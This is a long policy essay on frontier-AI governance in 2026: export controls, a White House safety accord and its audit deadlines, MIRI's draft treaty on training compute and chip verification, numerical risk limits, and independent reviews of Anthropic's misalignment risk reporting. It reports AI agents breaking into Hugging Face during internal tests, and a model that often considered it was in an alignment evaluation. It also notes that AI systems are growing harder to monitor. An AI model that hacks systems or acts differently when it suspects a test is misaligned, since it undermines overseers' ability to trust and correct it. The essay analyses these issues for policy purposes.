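Ten days after the signing, however, the Commerce Department used a different power, applying export controls to two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and a safer public version called Fable 5. The directive blocked foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone, presumably because it couldn't check each user's nationality.

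On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI said the restriction was at the government's request and should not "become the long-term default". The same day, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders, while Fable 5 stayed offline. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

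Two think tanks, one on the left and one on the right, call this licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, does so in its title, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes an involuntary system of preapproval. Both infer this from how the government treated two companies in one month, before the framework existed. OpenAI also had its own reasons for a gradual release, since it acknowledged that the model might bring unforeseen risks. The reviews would look more voluntary if a developer had released a covered model without one and suffered no consequences, but no such case has come to light. Until one does, there is reason to doubt that the government's request is voluntary, because it has just forced a competitor's product off the market.

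This power may be useful in a real emergency, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Fable and found only risks that other public models also had. If he was right, Anthropic lost more than two weeks of Fable sales for nothing, and it had no published standard to cite in its defense. Representative Trahan objected that there was "No law. No process. No oversight." Her FRONTIER Act would require written findings and a hearing for such a decision.

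### The testing center and the White House

CAISI, the Commerce Department center that tests frontier models, also has a role in these reviews. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The president prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", and on September 29 he ordered federal agencies to use the term. In official American documents, it therefore covers ordinary chatbots as well as machines that outperform people.

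In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there.

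Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports. Others hope that working closer to the president will bring the center more attention and money. The center's budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets and a tenth of what the June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorized. It also has no permanent director. The administration hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

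The center was never fully independent, because the president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at any time. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a test result, but the center has stopped publishing its reports, so outsiders could not tell if it did. Regular publication would protect the center's credibility better than any change to who it reports to. The center's independence also matters for legislation, because the SAFE AI draft and the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would both give it more to do.

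### The accord of September 29

The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* is about a page long, plus signatures. Besides President Trump, the signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

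1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also have to ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
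4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

For a one-page pledge, the accord is fairly specific about what companies must do. It covers training as well as release, so it would apply to the kind of internal test in which most of the 2026 break-ins happened. The promise that models will not hack is also easy to check after the fact, because another break-in would show that a company had failed to keep it.

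The accord covers only its signatories, which don't include Amazon or Microsoft, and it doesn't define a frontier model. Everyone who checks a company's controls works for the company, sits on its board or is paid by it. They must establish whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so weak controls that worked as designed would pass, as they would under the audits in Illinois. The accord doesn't specify any finding that would stop a training run, and it had no dates when it was signed. It commits no government staff or money.

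The accord also contains no penalty. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding".

A public promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and in 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. Facebook settled, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. A similar case over the accord would be difficult as long as the promises are this general. Adding detail to a voluntary pledge can make it slightly easier to enforce, because lawyers could more easily show that a company had falsely claimed to have hired an auditor than that its controls were not "robust".

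### The December schedule

On December 3 the six companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson are its vice chairs. The White House then published a set of deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out. By December 31, 2026, each company will:

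- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls

Each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027. It also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Under that wording, a company that tries to hold the meeting but doesn't has technically met the commitment.

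| Question | Accord as signed | After December 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Six companies | The same six, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI |
| What must they do? | Set up four layers of controls and audits | Also publish a roadmap and adopt minimum internal standards |
| Who checks? | Internal team, hired auditor, board committee | The same |
| What triggers intervention? | Unspecified "issues" | The same |
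| What is the penalty? | None | None |
| When does it start? | No date | December 31 and January 31 |
| Who has the staff and money? | The companies | The companies |

The schedule mainly answers the sixth question. Some of it is specific enough for a journalist to check on New Year's Day, such as whether a company has named an auditor.

The order of the deadlines is odd because the auditor has to be in place a month before the minimum standards are, so it might start work without knowing what to measure the company against. The standards are also internal, which suggests that each company will write its own. If so, all six auditors could reach favorable conclusions while holding their companies to different levels of safety. The board committees may also meet to review compliance on the day the standards are due, which would be too early to tell whether the companies are following them.

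The schedule sets no date for any auditor to finish, and it doesn't oblige companies to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government. By early November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies, and the December dates don't specify this either. Four weeks is a short time to find a qualified auditor in such a small field. Some companies may appoint an evaluator they already work with, which would meet the deadline but might not add any scrutiny.

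A few sentences would close most of these gaps. The companies could agree, for example, that by June 30, 2027, each auditor will report on whether the company met a common set of standards, that CAISSI will receive the full report, and that the company will publish a summary within 30 days. The agreement would still carry no penalty, but a missing or damning report would be visible. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to go through a similar cycle every six months.

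### What companies did with earlier promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including outside testing of their models and protection of unreleased weights. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple joined in 2024. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public, so some of those 11 probably protect their weights without disclosing it. But a commitment that nobody outside the company can check gives the public little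 assurance, even if the company keeps it.

The commitments companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 had a clearer deliverable. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. Later in 2025, twelve of the eventual 20 signatories had published one. Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) graded those twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria were strict, and the Seoul commitments didn't require companies to meet them. Still, the result is a fair warning about the December schedule, because a deadline and a named document got most signatories to publish something but didn't ensure that it was good.

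### For and against self-policing

Supporters of the accord can argue that it is faster than legislation. The companies signed it ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and they should all have auditors before Congress passes any bill on frontier models. Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act soon, its licensed verifiers might not start work until 2028. The companies can also revise their standards at the next meeting when models change, whereas the EU needed years to put its rules into force.

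Voluntary practice can also make legislation easier. Companies promised at Seoul to write safety frameworks, and California made the frameworks a legal duty the following year. Legislators found this easier because most of the leading labs were already writing them. If the six companies' auditors work out how to test safeguards against loss of control, Congress could adopt their method. The accord's clause about codification makes it a little harder for the signatories to object to such a law.

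Critics reply that the companies are policing themselves, as they were when the break-ins happened. A Newsweek commentary, summarized by *Media Monitor* (2026), argued that morality is a poor tool for regulating such a technology and isn't something people associate with corporate boardrooms. The accord also doesn't reduce competitive pressure. A company that finds a serious fault a week before a rival's launch will still lose money by fixing it, and the president's signature doesn't exempt the companies from antitrust law if they agree to hold back together.

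The accord's supporters disagree about whether it is a first step or a substitute for legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and spoke as if that settled the matter. Sacks's view could do harm if it spreads, because members of Congress who think the companies have dealt with the problem have less reason to vote for a bill that puts someone in charge of enforcement. Amodei's view would be easier to believe if the companies named the parts of the accord they want Congress to make compulsory.

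## An international limit on training the most powerful models

A national law can't stop training in another country, so people who want to halt or slow AI development usually ask for a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, contains a fifteen-article draft with figures for operations, chips, days and inspections. It is the most detailed answer to critics, who often call a treaty the vaguest demand of all. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* keeps the same figures.

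The draft agreement would start with the United States and China, and other countries would then join. It would stop everyone from building superintelligence until they could do so safely, which might take decades.

### The training caps

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An official then only has to measure the training run. The October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence gave officials no way to do this.

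The limits are:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Above 10²³ operations, further training of an existing model is illegal.
- Above 10²² operations, the developer must report the run in advance and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site.
- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train without permission.

These caps are far below current practice. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as the caps would allow. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that limit. People could keep using those models but could not upgrade them much.

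A developer with an approved training run would show its code and data to a new international office, the Coalition Technical Body, and use only methods on the office's list. The office could ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model looked dangerous. It could also permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

### A cluster that must register

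Suppose a start-up keeps three servers in one building, each with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The draft uses the H100 as its unit of computing capacity, and countries must register any cluster above 16 of them. Two servers would be exempt, but the third takes the start-up over the line:

> 3 × 8 × 989 trillion = 23,736 trillion operations per second (limit: 15,824 trillion)

The cluster also exceeds a separate limit on memory, with 1,920 gigabytes against 1,280. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $750,000.

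The government would have to register the cluster within 120 days of the treaty's start, listing its location, the number and type of chips, their connections and, where available, their serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days. The start-up would keep its chips but would probably have to move them to a monitored data center and use them remotely. Any later move would need 14 days' notice and approval. Splitting the servers among three offices to avoid registration would break the treaty.

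The threshold is 16 chips because that many would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The start-up's 24 chips could do it in about 16 months, and could reach 10²² in five days. But because the threshold is a fixed computing speed, it covers owners of fewer chips as chips get faster. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips already exceeds it.

### Limits on research

Better methods would let developers build stronger models without breaking the caps, so the draft restricts research too. The restrictions cover research that would greatly increase general capabilities or reduce the computing they need, as well as research on better AI chips and on training spread across many sites. The technical body would decide which research to monitor and which to ban. Governments would set the penalties, interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations.

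Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. The main hardware companies employ around a million people, though far fewer do crucial research.

This is the least precise part of the draft, because researchers often can't tell how much a method will help until they try it. It would also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. The closest precedent is a 1946 law that makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment anyone creates it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing such material, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

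### Inspections and the response to violations

Any member could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours of the order, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

The process for ordering an inspection has a serious flaw. An order needs a consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. Copying this rule would fix the problem, although no country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty.

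A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand extra monitoring, require the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. These decisions would also need a consensus, so the Council could not punish either founding member against its will.

The draft therefore lets a member act alone. A member with "credible evidence" that anyone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware after trying sanctions, or sooner in an emergency. It must announce what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

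Scher and colleagues argue that because frightened states might attack anyway, stating the threat of attack openly strengthens deterrence and makes abuse harder. But the attacker acts on its own judgment of the evidence, which the Council reviews only afterward. That judgment can be wrong, as when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist. Between the United States and China, the final penalty would be an attack on a nuclear power, and a cheating government might not believe the other side would carry it out.

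A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. A government leaving to build superintelligence would be the least likely to comply with that condition.

The draft still answers most of the seven questions. It describes many of its numbers as guesses, gives no budget, leaves domestic penalties to each country and postpones several definitions to annexes. Such gaps are fairly normal for a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also left the details of inspections to later agreements.

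### How inspectors would find the chips

An appendix to the draft sets out how soon inspectors should find clusters of each size. It allows two years for the smallest ones, which conflicts with the 120 days in the treaty text.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target for registration | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, power data, sales records |
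| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, power data, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Mandatory reports, sales records, whistleblowers |

At most sizes, a hidden cluster would need until about the target date to finish an illegal run, so a cheater who started on the first day might finish just as inspectors arrived. The largest sites could finish much sooner, but intelligence agencies probably already know where they are.

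Satellites are good at finding big data centers. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before any cooling, along with a substation and power lines that are hard to hide. Inspectors could also visit factories with similar power use, such as aluminum smelters, to check that nobody had converted them into data centers. But satellites would not find the start-up's 24 chips, which draw about 17 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home chargers for electric cars.

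For small clusters, inspectors would have to compare chip makers' sales records with the register. Smuggling leaves gaps in those records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 chips could supply a hundred hidden clusters of 1,000 chips, each able to finish an illegal training run in 12 days.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what they are used for. Training usually requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does. Slow cables between servers could therefore make large training runs impractical while still allowing operators to run finished models. Inspectors could also measure power use and rerun a sample of the work an operator had declared.

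*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that harmless and dangerous uses are hard to tell apart. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because the model spends much of its training producing answers, which looks like ordinary use.

Research on these methods is mostly about designs, not working systems. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programs. They concluded that countries could eventually verify limits on large-scale AI development, but that many of the tools had yet to be built or thoroughly tested. A 2024 estimate was that chip-based controls able to resist covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. In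 late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since then. Until such controls exist, inspectors would have to remain on site or the chips would have to be kept switched off.

### Location checks and the US defense bill

A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a coded message to a chip, which signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange:

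> greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets the chip's reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away, so it can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The main weakness is that someone who extracted the chip's key could have another machine near Singapore answer in place of the missing chip.

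Congress is close to requiring checks on exported chips. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding three export-control bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, his was the last approval the plan needed, and negotiators expected to release the full text within days. The bills would do the following:

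- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies that use such chips remotely, and gives Congress 30 days to block export licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
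- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines from companies such as the Dutch firm ASML, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls.

The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). At the end of November, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to install software that can track its processors for US audits.

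Even if chips can be tracked, the tracking could be weak. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods. One is a "periodic" audit, which a smuggler could prepare for if the dates were predictable. The department would also have a year to impose the requirement. The bill's final text may differ.

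These bills would build some of the tools a treaty needs, but their purpose is to keep chips out of China. They track exported chips and place no limit on what American companies train at home. Beijing denounced the measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The bills also give China more reason to make its own chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to count. Supporters can reply that slowing China's chip industry keeps production in fewer factories, which makes a later treaty easier to verify.

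### The call for red lines

A less drastic proposal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, came out in September 2025, two months before MIRI's draft. The Nobel laureate Maria Ressa presented it at the United Nations on behalf of more than 200 prominent signatories. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

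The call itself did not choose the lines. Its organizers listed possible ones, including:

- giving AI control over nuclear weapons
- using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring
- helping to develop weapons of mass destruction
- releasing uncontrolled hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure
- building systems that copy themselves without approval or that people can't shut down

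Some of these lines already exist in some form. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but set up no way to check compliance. The EU AI Act bans social scoring, with fines for violations. Other lines would need much more work. For example, officials could disagree about whether the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents crossed the line on hacking, since Hugging Face is not a utility like a power grid.

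Red lines would be less burdensome than a training cap because they leave most AI development unrestricted, and more governments might accept them. They also directly specify the harm to be prevented. But a developer may discover that a model has crossed a line only after training it, which is why MIRI's draft limits training itself.

Governments have not agreed on a set of red lines, and the deadline is less than four weeks away. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly decided to create a regular dialogue among governments and a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence but can't impose rules. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 over American objections. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

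### Would the United States and China sign?

A government has a strong reason to build superintelligence first if it expects to control it, but gains nothing by winning the race if it expects to lose control. The draft depends on both governments expecting to lose control, and on each believing that the other does too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither was worried enough in mid-2025, and that the deal would give up America's lead. They expect a pause by the United States alone to last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, which gives Washington little reason to go first.

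China would gain a freeze on the best American models, but it would have to give up a lot in return. American inspectors could refuse its training runs, and the research limits would stop it from improving its own AI chips. Because transfers of chip-making equipment would need a consensus of the Council, Washington could also block them and keep China behind in chip-making for as long as the treaty lasted.

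Supporters answer that rivals have made such agreements before. Abecassis, one of the draft's authors, compares the proposal to defensive alliances that former enemies formed against a common threat. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. There is also some political interest. AI was at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (September 2026). In an October poll quoted by josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

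Under MIRI's draft, the two countries could accept the terms in stages. They could start by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then exchange information about data centers and warn each other of large training runs. They would adopt the caps only after testing the inspections together. This is more plausible than signing all fifteen articles next year, but the early steps would not stop a dangerous model.

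### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear arms control shows that hostile countries can accept numerical limits and intrusive inspections. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, and the START I treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. Arms control also shows the value of banning activities that other countries can detect. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because a ban on them would have been hard to verify.

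The comparison with nuclear arms control is weaker than it looks, however. A warhead has no civilian use, whereas chips that can train a banned model can also run a hospital's software. Nuclear limits also mostly bound Washington and Moscow. China has never accepted a ceiling on its arsenal, and New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

Nuclear treaties can also remain useful despite some failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside the NPT, and North Korea left it and built them too, yet the treaty probably still kept the number of nuclear states down. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, one successful cheater would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

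### Hidden training and falling compute needs

A cheater might not need one large site, which is why MIRI's draft restricts research on distributed training. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens using computers on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6 × 10²² operations, six times the level at which the draft requires approval but far below the level it bans.

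Better methods are a larger problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given ability fall to a third each year. To keep the same protection, the 16-chip line would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor home computers. The research limits are meant to stop this progress in methods, but a single idea can also suddenly reduce the computing needed. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it to about a seventh.

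The draft's caps are already becoming outdated for the same reason. If that trend has continued since August 2025, 10²⁴ operations can now train a model that would have needed about 4 × 10²⁴ then, roughly what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. A treaty signed today with the same caps would permit models that the draft was meant to prevent.

In the version published in conference proceedings in July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still describe the agreement as technically sufficient "if implemented today". This assumes that existing models can't do much AI research themselves, which is less certain than it was in 2025. If they can, inspectors would have to control the use of finished models as well as the training of new ones. According to the 2025 draft, this would require much more invasive monitoring.

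### Concentrated power and lost benefits

The treaty would give two governments a veto over advanced AI everywhere, and countries outside it normally couldn't buy AI chips. Governments would also get new reasons to watch researchers, which an authoritarian state could easily abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative may be worse, because one to ten people might otherwise control a superintelligence. That is a fair point if someone can soon build a superintelligence that people can control. Otherwise, the treaty would create a surveillance system to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen.

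The draft allows countries to keep running existing models and to develop specialized ones for medicine, science and industry. They would mainly give up better general-purpose models, possibly for decades, and any cures and discoveries those models would have produced. A shorter halt would reduce this loss, but it might end before anyone knew how to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction justifies the loss. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million could reject the treaty even if they agreed with every figure in it.

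## What the detailed proposals leave undecided

Whether MIRI's treaty is worth its drawbacks depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much of that risk people will accept. The national laws and bills depend on the same judgment but mostly leave it to others. They also rely on tests to show whether a model is safe enough, and on there being enough qualified people to run those tests.

### Words in place of numbers

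A developer could not tell from the FRONTIER Act, California's vetoed SB 1047 or the EU's code whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster per year would be legal. The FRONTIER Act would hold the largest developers to "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model over an "imminent" catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have barred the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The EU's code requires each developer to decide what is acceptable and justify that decision.

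*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two examples of older industries with numerical limits on risk. In aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between those two levels, British operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

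Engineers prove the aviation figure by combining the failure rates of a plane's parts, which they know from testing and long service. Flying one plane for a billion hours would take 114,000 years. If a plane has three hydraulic systems and each fails in one flight-hour out of 1,000, all three fail together in one hour out of a billion. This multiplication works only if the systems fail independently, and safeguards on an AI model often don't. A prompt that gets past the safeguards on one copy of a model will usually get past them on every other copy.

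Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, like the tiers in the EU's code. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that these thresholds treat capability as a proxy for risk and don't express how likely harm is or how severe it would be. Many developers also rely on "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline, but they choose different baselines. A baseline that moves with each release is especially weak. If each of ten successive models adds 10% to the risk from the one before, each could pass as a small addition, although the total risk would have grown to about 2.6 times its original level.

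*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 8% for defining its risk tolerance, because the company's framework only implies a tolerance through its capability thresholds. The paper recommends that the company state the maximum acceptable risk for each danger, ideally as a probability and a severity.

### How a numerical limit would work

Suppose a law borrowed the upper British limit, so that each model could have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of enabling a biological attack that kills more than 50 people. A developer estimates that 20 groups a year will seek the model's help with such an attack and that 1% of them will get past its safeguards. It also estimates that 0.5% of the groups that succeed will then carry out an attack they could not have managed without the model. All of these figures are invented.

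> 20 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 per year

The model is ten times over the limit. The developer could comply by making the safeguards ten times harder to get past, and an inspector could test whether it had done so.

The other two inputs, the number of attempts a year and their success rate, are hard to estimate. An expert who expects 5 attempts a year and a success rate of 0.05% would put the risk at 1 in 40,000, and the model would pass without any changes. Another who expects 100 attempts and a success rate of 5% would put it at 1 in 20. Their answers differ by a factor of 2,000, and there is no record of past AI-assisted attacks to show who is closer. Aviation has decades of data on its parts, and those parts don't adapt to safeguards as attackers do.

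Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each model or to the whole industry. If fifty models were on the market and each carried the full permitted risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of a disaster would be about 0.5% a year and nearly 10% over twenty years. An industry-wide limit would avoid this, but someone would have to divide it among competing companies.

Multiplying probability by severity doesn't work for the worst harms. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that if releasing a model carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. The FRONTIER Act weighs benefits against risks, so an assessor who treated the severity as infinite would have to fail every model, and one who rounded the chance down to zero would ignore the danger. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by setting a separate probability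 limit for each level of severity, and lawmakers could do the same.

Another option is red lines, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. Applying a red line doesn't require weighing benefits, but someone still has to determine whether a model has crossed it.

With errors this large, a numerical limit could seem more precise than it is, and a developer slightly over the limit would be tempted to lower one of its guesses. I think a limit would still be better than the word "acceptable", because the developer would have to write down its guesses and critics could challenge each one.

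### What METR could conclude about Anthropic's models

In August 2026 Anthropic published the *Risk Report* (2026), a long assessment of the dangers from its own models. Its table of contents sets out the argument as a chain of claims stated in words. For instance, expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) is "low", and severe misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company has raised its overall rating for this danger from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

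Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept their conclusions.

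Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

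The review shows how much an approval rule would depend on the burden of proof. METR's best guess could have satisfied a regulator who had to approve any model not shown to be dangerous, but not one who had to refuse approval until the developer ruled out misalignment. The review is not evidence that the models of July 2026 were about to cause a disaster.

An approval based on a model's limited abilities also has to expire quickly, because abilities grow. They are also hard to measure. In June, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities, which would have required more and harder tasks.

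Better access reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-run research. In May, METR had found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject.

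Outsiders would find it hard to check METR's judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could accelerate other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to read it. An audit law that gave officials the full report and the public a redacted one would face the same trade-off between letting the public check the auditor's judgment and withholding information that could accelerate other developers. Officials could see why the auditor reached its conclusion if they had someone who could follow the argument.

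### Models that suspect a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026, AISI reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

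The 96% figure makes good behavior in a test harder to interpret, and a rough calculation shows by how much. However, the figure doesn't show that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it, and considering a possibility is weaker than believing it.

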